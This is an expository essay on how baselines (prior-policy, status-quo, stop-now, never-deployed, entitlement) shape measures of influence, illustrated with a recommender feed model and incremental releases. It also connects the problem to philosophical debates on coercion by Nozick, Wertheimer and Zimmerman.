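# Prior-policy and status-quo baselines: how measures of influence exempt what an agent already does

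## What it means to measure influence against a baseline

A baseline is the alternative course of events against which someone compares an agent's conduct to decide whether, and how much, the agent influenced something. The agent can be a person, a company, a government or a piece of software. Two baselines are common in practice. Under a prior-policy baseline, the agent goes on behaving as it has so far. Under a status-quo baseline, the world or the affected person stays in the present state, whatever produced it. Both are convenient, but long-standing influence measures at or near zero under both because it is already part of the baseline. If the people who run a check also move the baseline forward after every change they accept, many small changes can add up to a large one that no check flagged.

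Suppose a social media feed has put angry political posts at the top of every user's screen for ten years, and nobody has changed the ranking rule in that time. The ranking has made users angrier about politics than they would otherwise be, but their anger levelled off some years ago. Does the feed influence them today?

Whether a ranked feed influences its users depends on what the feed is compared with. An engineer who compares this week's feed with last week's will find no influence, while a user who remembers the platform before ranking was introduced will say there is plenty. Both can be right, because they are using different baselines. A question about influence therefore has to specify "relative to what?", as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

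### Boundaries, infiltration and exfiltration

Worries about influence are usually about what gets inside a person, so we need to define "inside". In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the word "boundary" for a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, or a national border.

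A later instalment, Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, states the idea mathematically. It divides the world into an environment (E), a boundary, and the system's interior, which Critch calls its viscera (V). The boundary has a passive side (P), made up of the system's perceptions and mostly controlled by the environment, and an active side (A), made up of its actions and mostly controlled by the viscera. For a user of the feed, V is what the user believes, feels and wants, P is what the user sees on the screen, A is what the user types and taps, and E is everything else, including the company's servers and its ranking rule.

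Infiltration is influence that gets in without passing through perception. Critch measures it with conditional mutual information, which is the amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, for someone who already knows a third:

Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

The primes mark the next moment in time. Imagine an observer who knows the system's interior, actions and perceptions now, and wants to predict its interior and actions a moment later. Infiltration is how much it would help that observer to know the state of the environment as well. Critch then combines the results over time, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. Exfiltration is the same idea pointed outwards, the extent to which the interior leaks into the world by some route other than the system's actions:

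Exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

A plain-language summary, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, glosses exfiltration in terms of privacy. When both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect.

These definitions leave out much of what people mean by influence. A post that the user reads arrives through P, which the observer already knows, so it adds nothing to infiltration however much it changes the user. A sedative in the water supply would count as infiltration. Critch also allows that some crossings are harmless. Two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA have crossed each other's boundaries, but if each opened its membrane by its own decision rule, neither has violated the other's boundary.

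As a working definition, then, a boundary crossing is an effect of one agent on the inside of another (its beliefs, preferences or choices) that does not pass through the second agent's own control. The feed is hard to classify because the user opened the app willingly and read the posts, but never chose the ranking and may not know that there is one. Critch's formula counts all of this as perception. Anyone who thinks that a hidden ranking bypasses the user's control will want to count as proper perception only what the user has some say over. The baseline problem arises whichever view is right.

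### A nudge that never varies

It is tempting to treat influence as something to read off from data: watch the feed, watch the users, and see how closely the two go together. The standard tool is plain mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log ( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) )

where the sum runs over every pair of values that X and Y can take. Let X be how hard the feed promotes angry posts and Y how angry the user is. The feed has promoted them equally hard every day for ten years, so X has one value and its probability is 1. The joint probability P(x, y) is then just P(y), the fraction inside the logarithm is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Mutual information is exactly zero, however strong the effect. Tightening the boundary does not rescue infiltration either, since an observer learns nothing from a fact about the environment that never changes. And yet if the company stopped the promotion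 tomorrow, its users would (let's suppose) gradually calm down.

*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes the same problem in epidemiology. When everyone in a population is equally exposed to the cause of a disease, studies that compare sick people with healthy ones will fail to detect that cause and will identify only the people who are most susceptible. If everybody smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. The same study design, applied to the feed's users, would find that some have an irritable temperament but would miss the feed's effect on them.

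Dependence can also overstate influence. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) note in *Quantifying causal influences* that mutual information can be well above zero where X has no effect on Y, because a third factor drives both. For example, a bad week in politics fills the feed with angry posts and also makes people angry, so the number of angry posts and people's anger would rise together even if nobody looked at the feed.

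They also recount a toy model in which two series copy each other, each taking at every step the value the other had one step earlier. A common measure called transfer entropy captures how much one series' past improves a forecast of the other, beyond what the other's own past provides. Transfer entropy is zero here, even though each series fully determines the other, because each series repeats every two steps and its own past therefore predicts it completely. A personalised feed would fit this model if it showed people whatever they wanted yesterday and they wanted whatever it had shown them yesterday.

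One fix is to measure the influence the feed could have. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, distinguish factual influence, which depends on how the cause currently varies, from potential influence, which does not. They give the example of an imaginary city with very few smokers, where smoking inevitably leads to lung cancer. The factual influence of smoking on cancer is small there, but its potential influence is very high. They measure potential influence as the largest mutual information between cause and effect that any pattern of variation in the cause could produce.

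This gives the ten-year feed a large positive score. But the goal is to measure the effect of the policy that the feed actually follows, and potential influence depends only on how users would respond to each possible setting. A feed that has promoted anger for a decade therefore gets the same score as an equally powerful feed that has never promoted anything.

### Influence as a difference between two policies

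That requires a second policy to compare it with. The causal definition of influence is

D( P(X | do(policy)), P(X | do(baseline)) )

X is what the agent may influence, at a stated date, such as how angry users will be about politics a year from now. P(X | …) is the distribution of X, which in this example is how many users would be at each level of anger. The policy is the rule the agent acts by, and the baseline is the alternative it is compared with. D measures the distance between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

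The word "do" carries most of the weight. It marks an intervention. P(X | ranking on) describes the people who are found with the ranking on, and they may have it on because they were angry to begin with. P(X | do(ranking on)) describes what would happen if somebody reached in and switched it on for everyone. As Janzing and colleagues explain, the two agree only when the dependence between cause and effect comes from a direct influence, with no common cause behind both. With "do" in place, a nudge that never varies is no longer invisible. The definition compares a world that has the nudge with a world that lacks it, and it does not matter that nobody has ever seen the second world. (It matters a great deal to anyone who has to estimate the number.)

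Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this comparison into a safety constraint. At each moment, they measure the distance between the average preferences people would have under an AI system's policy and the average they would have under a baseline policy. They cap both the distance at any one moment and the total over time. But a feed that drives half its users to one political extreme and half to the other may leave the average unchanged, which is a reason to compare whole distributions.

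Kanwal and Tran list the choice of baseline policy among the open research questions. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings, or a human tutor for an educational system.

That is an honest choice, but it doesn't settle the baseline. However well researchers refine D, its value can range from zero to a very large number depending on which baseline they use. If the baseline is the agent's existing policy, the two distributions are identical and D is zero, whatever the evidence about the users.

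### Five baselines for one feed

A prior-policy baseline exempts what an agent already does. It compares a company's feed with the same feed under the existing ranking rule, so the feed's measured influence is zero as long as nobody changes the rule. If the company proposes to promote angry posts slightly more, the measure includes only the effect of the increase.

A status-quo baseline replaces the comparison policy with today's distribution of anger among users, held fixed. Influence is then any change from that distribution that the feed causes.

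The prior-policy baseline is what the agent already does, and the status-quo baseline is the state it has produced. They are easy to confuse because neither changes in a settled system, but they give different results when something does change. Suppose the ranking rule stays fixed while users get angrier every year. The feed has no influence measured against the prior-policy baseline, but a lot measured against the status-quo baseline. Now suppose users begin to tire of politics, and the company increases the promotion just enough to keep them as angry as before. The feed has no influence measured against the status-quo baseline, because anger hasn't changed, but it does have influence measured against the prior-policy baseline, because users would have become less angry under the old rule. In the original case, where the rule is old and anger has levelled off, influence is zero against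 both baselines. Such influence is entrenched, meaning it has gone on long enough to become part of the behaviour or state used as the baseline.

Under a stop-now baseline, the agent stops acting from the present moment, but its past effects remain. The company switches off the ranking today and shows posts in chronological order to users who keep the habits and opinions they have picked up. If users would calm down within months, the feed scores as a strong influence on next year's anger. If ten years of ranking have made the anger permanent, stopping changes nothing and the score is zero again, even though the feed caused the anger.

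Only a never-deployed baseline, in which the agent never acted, counts all of the agent's influence. It compares the users with how they would be after ten years without the ranking.

An entitlement baseline is set by what the affected person is owed, rather than by a forecast. For example, the company may have promised posts in chronological order when people signed up, or users may have a claim to a ranking that they know about and can turn off. In medicine, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) remark in *Counterfactual harm* that the natural comparison for a negligent decision is a standard clinical policy, meaning the care that a patient could properly expect. But someone has to argue for the entitlement, and the argument may not persuade everybody. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) concedes that reasonable people can disagree about the right default and so reach different verdicts.

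### Reasons for starting from the present

People still use prior-policy and status-quo baselines mostly because they are practical to measure. The company has logs of what its feed does now, and it can survey its current users. A baseline that departs from existing behaviour requires knowing how people would respond to conditions that may never have occurred. Janzing and colleagues point out that this cannot be learned from observational data, even if we know which causes lead to which effects. They prefer a measure of factual influence to one of potential influence for the same reason, since the effects of rare settings are hard to estimate from sparse data.

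This problem is worst for the never-deployed baseline. We can't construct it by removing the ranking from today's world, because over ten years without the ranking, users might have left for a competitor with a nastier one, the platform might have gone bankrupt, or newspapers might have adapted in ways nobody can now reconstruct. Even doing nothing is hard to specify, since an inactive feed could be chronological, random or blank. Carroll and colleagues, whose formal definition of influence uses an inaction policy, acknowledge that such a policy is hard to pin down in practice but still find it useful for theory.

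Another argument is that people arrange their lives around services as they are. A shop may get most of its customers through the feed, and a scattered family may use it to keep in touch. Similarly, in bargaining theory each party needs a fallback, the outcome it gets if talks collapse. Critch argues that a fallback means little unless something protects it from what happens in the negotiation, and proposes looking for it in the protections that already exist. A known present state can serve as a fallback, while a disputed history of how things would have gone mostly gives the parties something else to argue about.

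Withdrawing a system can also do harm, so for some systems it is plainly wrong to treat switching off as the neutral act, as stop-now baselines do. Kanwal and Tran mention people who rely on AI therapists and AI romantic partners as their main source of emotional support. Suddenly losing the service would affect such a person more than most things anyone else did to them that year. Under a prior-policy baseline, the shutdown counts as a large change, which seems right.

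How far this argument applies depends on the service. Kanwal and Tran also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less but were also less polarised and reported greater well-being. Some of what looks like reliance may be closer to a habit that people are better off without. Kanwal and Tran accept a version of this difficulty for their own framework. They write that a baseline of no intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation but is not enough where people's existing preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. An addict's reliance on the supply and the danger of sudden withdrawal are good reasons to taper the dose, but the dealer still has influence over the addict.

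## A worked example: a recommender that has nudged its users for years

A small model shows how far apart the scores under these baselines can be. Its numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody has fitted them to a real platform. Take one user of a feed and one topic, politics, and let s be the share of the user's time on the feed that goes to politics. From one week to the next the share changes like this:

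s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.1(0.30 − s(t)) + n

Left alone, this user would spend 30% of their time on politics. If something moves them away from 30%, they close a tenth of the remaining gap each week. The last term, n, is the nudge, the amount the feed's ranking adds to the share each week.

The share settles where the user's own drift cancels the nudge. Setting s(t+1) equal to s(t) gives s = 0.30 + 10n, which is 0.30 without a nudge and 0.50 with n = 0.02. Suppose the company has used n = 0.02 for years. Each week the ranking pushes the share up by 0.02 and the user drifts back down by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, so an observer sees the share stay at 0.50.

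### Four scores for one nudge

Since s is a single number, we can measure influence as the difference between the share under the company's policy and the share under the baseline. If the company keeps nudging, how much does it influence the user from here on?

Under a prior-policy baseline, the measured influence is zero, because both sides of the comparison start at 0.50 and follow the same equation with the same n. This holds for any value of n.

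A status-quo baseline holds the share at 0.50. Continued nudging also keeps it at 0.50, so the score is zero again, this time because the baseline measures only net change, and the nudge and the user's drift cancel. If someone had applied the same baseline when the nudging began and the user was at 0.30, the score would have been 0.02 after one week and 0.13 after ten. The nudge is as strong now as it was then, but the user's share has stopped changing.

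Under a stop-now baseline, the user starts at 0.50 and drifts back towards 0.30, and after k weeks the share is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.9^k. Continued nudging therefore scores 0.20 × (1 − 0.9^k), which is 0.02 after one week, about 0.13 after ten, and 0.20 in the long run. Under a never-deployed baseline the user would have been at 0.30 all along, and the score is 0.20 at every date. (The model has no entitlement in it, so an entitlement baseline gives no number.)

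Now suppose that the company, or a new owner, turns the nudge off. The same four baselines give these scores:

| Baseline | Keep nudging: 1 week | 10 weeks | Long run | Stop nudging: 1 week | 10 weeks | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Status-quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Stop-now | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never-deployed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0 |

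A status-quo baseline attributes the whole change to whoever stops the nudge. The new owner scores 0.20 for leaving the user alone, because the user then drifts back to what they would have chosen anyway. The old owner, who held the user at 0.50 for years, scores zero. The scores would be the same whether or not the user had come to depend on the feed.

The never-deployed row is odd too, because a company that has just stopped nudging still scores 0.18 after a week. This score reflects the leftover effect of earlier nudging, which researchers can measure. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how their team at Google did so for search advertising. They showed two groups of users different ads for months, then treated both groups identically and looked for any remaining difference in behaviour, which could only come from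 the earlier exposure. In the model, the leftover effect is 0.07 after ten weeks. Adding it to the stop-now score of 0.13 gives the never-deployed score of 0.20.

### How the model compares with published ones

Several published models of the loop between a recommender and its users have nearly the same form. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, give a user an opinion between −1 and +1, which changes with every news item:

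next opinion = α × starting opinion + β × current opinion + γ × slant of the item

The slant is +1 or −1, and the three weights add up to 1. The worked example likewise puts a weight of 0.1 on a fixed starting point and 0.9 on the current value, then adds a push. But Rossi and colleagues' recommender reacts to the user. It usually shows whichever slant has earned the higher proportion of clicks, and occasionally shows the other one. For example, a user might start at 0.30 and see the less successful slant 5% of the time. With weights of 0.15 on the starting opinion, 0.70 on the current opinion and 0.15 on the slant, their formulas put the user's average settled opinion at 0.60 if positive items get ahead and −0.30 if negative items do. A chance run of early clicks can therefore decide which way the same user goes, which can't happen with a constant nudge.

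In the same model, the choice of inactive feed can considerably change the measured distortion. Rossi and colleagues measure distortion against a recommender that picks slants at random. Random news moves this user towards the middle, to 0.15, so the distortion in the positive case is 0.45. A user who received no news at all would presumably have stayed at 0.30, and the distortion against that baseline is 0.30.

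Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, start from psychology experiments instead. One effect they include is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often, which they model as a preference that moves a constant fraction of the way towards whatever the feed shows. In one experiment they cite, each additional showing of a product's shape raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Another effect is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to a usual level, which they model as a steady drift back to a fixed baseline, represented by the 0.1(0.30 − s) term in the worked example.

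The two effects can be combined by replacing the constant n with something like 0.04(1 − s), which each week moves the user 4% of the remaining way towards a diet of nothing but politics. The share again settles at 0.50, where the weekly push is again 0.02, but the push differs at other shares. The exposure version can never push the share past 100%, while a constant nudge above 0.07 would, so the simpler model makes sense only for small nudges. For much the same reason, Curmei and colleagues criticise models that let preferences grow without limit.

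They also model operant conditioning, in which people come to like content that turned out better than they expected. In their simulations, this made preferences swing instead of settling. They found no record of such swings in the psychological literature and tested none of their models on data from a real platform, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this result. If real users did behave that way, a status-quo baseline would have no settled state to hold fixed.

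The worked example also assumes that the user never notices their opinion changing. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who compare their current opinion with their starting one. Whenever the gap reaches a set tolerance, they become less likely to click on what the platform recommends. If the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends are both far enough from the user's starting opinion, the chance of a click falls to zero in the long run, and the recommendations stop having any direct effect.

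A user like that, with a tolerance of 0.03, would start skipping political posts long before reaching 0.50, but only if they remembered where they began. A user who only compared this week with last week would never react, because they would see a change of at most 0.02, even in the week when the nudging started.

### Ten releases that all pass

Companies can make the same mistake as that forgetful user. Suppose the company began with no nudge and reached n = 0.02 through ten releases of its ranking software, six months apart, each adding 0.002 to n. Each release raises the settled share by ten times that amount, or 0.02. A reviewer compares each new release with the version already running and approves it if the settled share changes by no more than 0.03.

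The first release raises the share from 0.30 to 0.32 and passes. The company then makes that version the new comparison point, and the next release raises the share to 0.34 and also passes. The other eight releases pass the same way. After five years the share has risen by 0.20 to 0.50, nearly seven times the tolerance, but the reviewer has never seen a difference larger than 0.02.

Had the reviewer compared each release with a never-deployed baseline of 0.30, the second release would have failed, because 0.34 is 0.04 away.

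The result doesn't depend on the nudge being constant. In the exposure version, ten equal steps from 0 to 0.04 in the strength of the push also take the share from 0.30 to 0.50. The first step adds about 0.027 and the last about 0.015, and all ten pass. (Changes that multiply, as can happen when developers test each language model against the one before, accumulate in a similar way.)

This reviewer can see the settled effect of every release, which is unrealistic. In practice, reviewers rely on the difference measured in a short experiment. After two weeks, a release that will eventually add 0.02 has added only 0.02 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.0038, less than a fifth of the total. If the reviewer applies the 0.03 limit to two-week results, a single release could pass and eventually move the share by more than 0.15, about five times the limit.

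Two weeks is a realistic length for a test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with experimenters from 15 online platforms, cites an earlier survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. It also reports that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on how many people use it daily can take around a month to reach half its final size. At that speed, a two-week test would pick up a little under 30% of the final effect. The effects of advertising can be slower to appear. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

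There is also some evidence for the kind of curve used in the worked example, which gradually approaches a settled value. Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten groups of Google users who saw different amounts and rankings of ads, and found that each group's willingness to click on ads levelled off along roughly the same exponential curve.

Experimenters mostly don't consider short tests a serious problem, and for their purposes they may be right. The workshop's participants agreed that effects rarely change direction over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Someone deciding whether to launch mainly needs to know whether a change is good or bad. But a limit on influence concerns the size of the effect, and a short test can miss most of an effect even if it always gets the direction right.

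### What the ratchet depends on

The releases add up like this only if the company re-anchors, the check has a tolerance above zero, and the steps tend to go in the same direction.

If the baseline is never re-anchored, every release is compared with the original share of 0.30, and the share never exceeds 0.33 as long as the company withdraws every release that fails. Now suppose the company fixes its baseline only after the tenth release, when the share is already 0.50. The nudge can then add at most another 0.03, but the 0.20 it added over the previous five years is part of the baseline and scores zero. A fixed baseline keeps influence from accumulating, but it can be used to measure entrenched influence only if it dates from before that influence began.

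With a tolerance of zero, the first release fails. But no experiment can enforce a tolerance of zero, because two groups of users will always differ slightly by chance, and the reviewer has to allow for differences that could be due to chance. A tolerance of exactly zero would also prevent the company from ever reducing the nudge.

Lowering the tolerance mostly slows the drift. A limit of 0.01 would catch a step of 0.02, but if each step is split into four of 0.005, the share still reaches 0.50, after forty releases instead of ten. The total change can be as large as the number of releases times the tolerance. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with over ten million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year. Forty is small by comparison, even though most experiments never lead to a launch and many launches have nothing to do with how much politics users see.

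If the steps don't lean in one direction, they partly cancel. If each of the ten releases is equally likely to raise or lower the settled share by 0.02, the typical total (the root mean square) is 0.02 × √10, or about 0.06, instead of 0.20. The chance that all ten go up is one in 1,024. Random steps can still exceed the check's tolerance of 0.03, since about three times in four the total after ten releases is at least 0.04 in one direction or the other. But the total grows only with the square root of the number of releases when the steps are random, and in proportion to that number when they lean. If the same change is split into a hundred steps of 0.002, the leaning total is still 0.20, while the typical random total falls to 0.02.

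### Why engagement makes the steps lean

The recommender can lead users to read more politics even if nobody at the company wants that. Suppose its engineers test twenty changes to the ranking, ten that would raise n by 0.002 each and ten that would lower it by the same amount, and the company launches the ones that increase clicks. If people click more when they spend more of their time on politics, the ten changes that raise n will win their tests and the other ten will lose, so selection alone will raise the share to 0.50.

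Rossi and colleagues' model assumes that engagement rises with the strength of the opinion being nudged. Users are likelier to click on items that match their opinion, and the stronger the opinion, the likelier the click. When the recommender shows the user's own side 95% of the time, a user with an opinion of 0.30 clicks on about 64% of the items and a user at 0.60 clicks on 77%. So a recommender that optimizes only for clicks gets more of them from more extreme users, and in most of their simulations users ended up more extreme than they started.

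Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, got a similar result with simulated users whose preferences can point in any direction around a circle. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement drove these users towards one region of the circle, and the effect was stronger when training rewarded long-run engagement than when it rewarded only the next click. The researchers had deliberately made users in that region more predictable, and therefore easier to please. The result therefore shows that a recommender will exploit such a region if one exists, but not how common those regions are on real platforms.

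The selection pressure certainly exists on real platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement, and that people spend more time on these feeds than on chronological ones. The lean is also steadier because, as the finding on effects showed, they rarely change direction, so a change that wins a two-week test will usually keep winning.

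The exceptions all come from companies that measured effects over longer periods. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, who became more active in the first month but less active after two years. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, after long studies showed that heavy advertising was teaching people to ignore ads. A company that selects releases by what users do in two years' time may therefore push users in the opposite direction from one that selects by what they do in two weeks. Its releases will still tend to push users in one direction, and a check that resets its baseline with each release will still miss the cumulative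 effect.

### Keeping the anchor fixed or keeping a running total

A company that wants to stop the ratchet without banning change can use a fixed anchor, comparing every release with the same old baseline. Or it can use a cumulative budget, where it keeps comparing each release with the one before but adds up the differences and stops when the sum passes a limit. In the worked example, the two methods give the same answer. Each release differs from the one before by 0.02, so the sum reaches 0.04 after two releases. That exceeds a budget of 0.03 at the same release where the fixed anchor would have caught the change.

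The budget has to count increases as positive and decreases as negative. Otherwise, ten random steps would use up 0.20 of budget even if they cancelled out and left the user at 0.30.

The two methods differ in what the company has to know. For a fixed anchor, it must know what users would be doing today under the old policy, and the most direct way to find out is to leave some users on it. Spotify's *cumulative holdback evaluation* does this by keeping a small percentage of users on a version without any of the recent changes and comparing it with the product that has them all. Cunningham and colleagues describe team goals at other platforms that are based on similar comparisons, typically over six to twelve months. If the company then moves those users to the current version and starts again with a new group, it is still re-anchoring, only more slowly. With a release every six months, holding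 a group back for a year would show a change of 0.04, but holding it back for six months would show only 0.02, and everything would pass.

Holding users back for years means that engineers have to maintain the old version and some users miss out on real improvements. Held-back users also don't show exactly what would have happened without the nudge, because they have friends on the current version. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, a platform can keep changing someone's opinion through their friends even if that person ignores every recommendation. A comparison between the two groups would then understate the effect.

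Carroll and colleagues propose estimating the anchor instead. They train a model on records of what the platform showed people and what they chose, then use it to predict how the same people's preferences would have developed under a different recommender. One anchor they consider is the user's initial preferences, which in the worked example stays at 0.30. This anchor needs the least information, but if an election year would have moved the user to 0.40 without the feed, the measure still attributes the extra 0.10 to the feed. Their other anchor is how preferences would have moved under a random recommender, which allows for such changes. To estimate it, the company needs varied past data and a correct model of how people choose between items. Carroll and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated users.

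A cumulative budget requires neither an old version nor a model of a world without the nudge. It does require the eventual effect of every release, and it assumes that these effects add up. Two-week results would understate the effects. Each release would be entered as 0.0038, so the running total would not pass 0.03 until the eighth release, by which time the actual change is 0.16. If the company enters a zero whenever a result is too small to distinguish from chance, the total may never move. Effects also don't always add up. Spotify warns that ten changes that each improved some measure by 1% may together produce much more or much less than 10%.

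Selection also tends to make companies overestimate the total when they sum the results of their launched experiments, because a change is more likely to be launched if chance made it look better than it is. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain this bias in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They correct for it by pulling each estimate towards zero, more strongly when the experiment was noisy. In 167 experiments that Meta later repeated, the adjusted estimates differed from the repeat results by about a fifth less, on average, than the raw estimates did.

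For a budget on influence, though, an overestimate is the safer error, because the budget then runs out early. The correction, which pulls estimates towards zero, could be more dangerous. Mudd and colleagues acknowledge that it can go too far when the true effects are not centred on zero, and in a ratchet they are not, because all the steps go in the same direction.

A company that has kept neither an old version nor a running total can still learn something by switching the nudge off for some of its users. The gap between those users and everyone else would be 0.13 after ten weeks and almost 0.20 after a year. The experiment finds nearly all of the influence only because the model's user drifts all the way back to 0.30 without the nudge. If years of reading politics had instead raised the user's own resting point to 0.40, a nudge of 0.01 would be enough to keep them at 0.50, and the same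 experiment would show an influence of at most 0.10, however long it ran.

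## Slavery examples in Nozick and Gauthier, and the default in definitions of harm

Philosophers encountered the baseline problem while trying to define when one person coerces another. Most hold that threats coerce and offers don't. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept, so telling them apart requires a baseline. As Scott Anderson remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, "your money or your life" is robbery in a back alley but may be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

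### An offer to stop the beatings

The best-known hard case comes from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). A slave owner beats a slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day the owner says there will be no beating the next day if and only if the slave performs a certain task. The slave dislikes the task, but less than a beating.

Nozick compares a proposal with the normal or expected course of events, where "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. The slave predicts a beating, and compared with that, the owner is proposing an improvement and therefore making an offer. But people morally ought not to beat one another, and by that standard the owner is making a threat. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and the moral baseline.

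The statistical baseline in this case is a prior-policy baseline, since it assumes that the owner will go on as before. The slave would consider the deal only because of years of beatings, yet these are not held against the owner in the comparison, and the proposal to skip one is treated as a benefit to the slave.

In such conflicts, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave prefers the morally expected course, with no beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

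The rule doesn't always select the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says the addict must now also do something disagreeable to get it. If the dealer morally should supply no drugs, the new terms take away nothing the addict ought to have had. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement to going without, so Nozick uses the usual arrangement as the baseline and calls the proposal a threat.

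Both verdicts seem right, but the addict's case shows that the rule is weak when an influence has lasted long enough to shape what people prefer. The addict prefers the usual arrangement because of the addiction, which the dealer's earlier sales have sustained. Likewise, someone who has used a ranked feed for ten years may well prefer it to the feed they would otherwise have had, and Nozick's rule would then make the existing ranking the baseline for judging the company that runs it.

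The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed that the recipient's preferences should matter in every case, even where the statistical and moral baselines agree, but this makes things worse. Anderson objects that most customers would prefer free electricity, so under his proposal a utility that proposes to cut off people who don't pay their bills would seem to be coercing them.

### Whether the baseline should be a moral one

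Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard defence of a moralised baseline, does not use the recipient's preferences to set that baseline. Under Wertheimer's test, a proposal coerces if it is a threat and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. A proposal is a threat if the person making it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which usually means violating the recipient's rights. In Kiener's examples of the second condition, someone who will lose an arm unless they damage a car may be entitled to damage it, but nobody is entitled to kill a person to save their own flowers.

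The first part of the test is an entitlement baseline, which can reverse a verdict even when the parties have no history. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a set of lecture notes on Wertheimer, gives the example of a passer-by who proposes to rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. Without the passer-by the swimmer would drown, so the proposal is an offer on a statistical baseline. If the passer-by already has a duty to attempt the rescue, the proposal is a threat to withhold something the swimmer is owed.

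A moralised baseline draws distinctions that people want to draw, such as that "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" isn't, though the penalty is the same. It also helps explain why coercion matters in law. A threat usually has to be wrongful to cancel a contract or excuse a crime, and Kiener reports that philosophers who reject moralised accounts often admit that they can't explain this requirement without a value judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thinks the right baseline depends on what is at issue, but that questions about wrongfulness and responsibility need a moral one.

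The best objection to a moralised baseline is that it makes coercion useless as evidence. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) considers an old dispute over whether a worker who must take a bad job or starve is coerced. Nozick had argued that the worker chooses voluntarily as long as everybody else acted within their rights. Zimmerman replies that we would then have to settle who has which rights before we could tell whether the wage is coercive, and by that point the answer would no longer matter. Socialists and free-marketeers had believed they were arguing about freedom, and that a finding of coercion would count against the economic system.

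Measures of influence face the same objection. If we define a feed's influence on its users as how far it departs from what they are owed, then nobody can cite that influence as a reason to think they are owed something different.

Zimmerman also thinks that moralised accounts misidentify what is wrong with coercion. In his view, coercion is wrong because it makes people unfree, by putting them in a situation they strongly want not to be in. The slave owner has broken an earlier obligation, but that doesn't explain what is bad about being coerced. Some coercion also breaks no obligation. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone legitimately.

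Zimmerman keeps the statistical baseline and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer, but argues that some offers are coercive. An offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer to have started from some other feasible situation, and the person making the offer actively prevents them from being in it. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves them on a remote island, and returns the next day to offer a terrible job as the alternative to starving. Now suppose instead that the owner of the island's other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, finds the worker first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces them.

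Anderson reads Zimmerman as using a baseline of how the recipient would fare without the proposer's interference. This is useful for entrenched influence because it replaces the question of what people are owed with a question about causes. If the interference is ongoing, this is close to a stop-now baseline. On Zimmerman's account, a slave owner who inherited the slave still coerces by preventing the slave from leaving. If the interference is over, as with the kidnapping, the baseline has to predate it, like a never-deployed baseline. In both cases, how long someone has been interfering doesn't excuse them.

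But I doubt that causes alone can settle whether an offer is coercive. An editor of the journal that published the article put two cases to Zimmerman. In one, a thief steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, and offers to return it in exchange for an unpleasant favour. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it years earlier, and the rightful owner takes it back and then makes the same offer. In both cases someone takes the car from a person who depends on it, and the only important difference is whose car it was. Zimmerman is unsure about the second case, and suggests that we may have to give up a few intuitions to keep an otherwise good theory. I suspect most people would say that the rightful owner isn't coercing anyone, and if they're correct, coercion depends on rights as well as causes.

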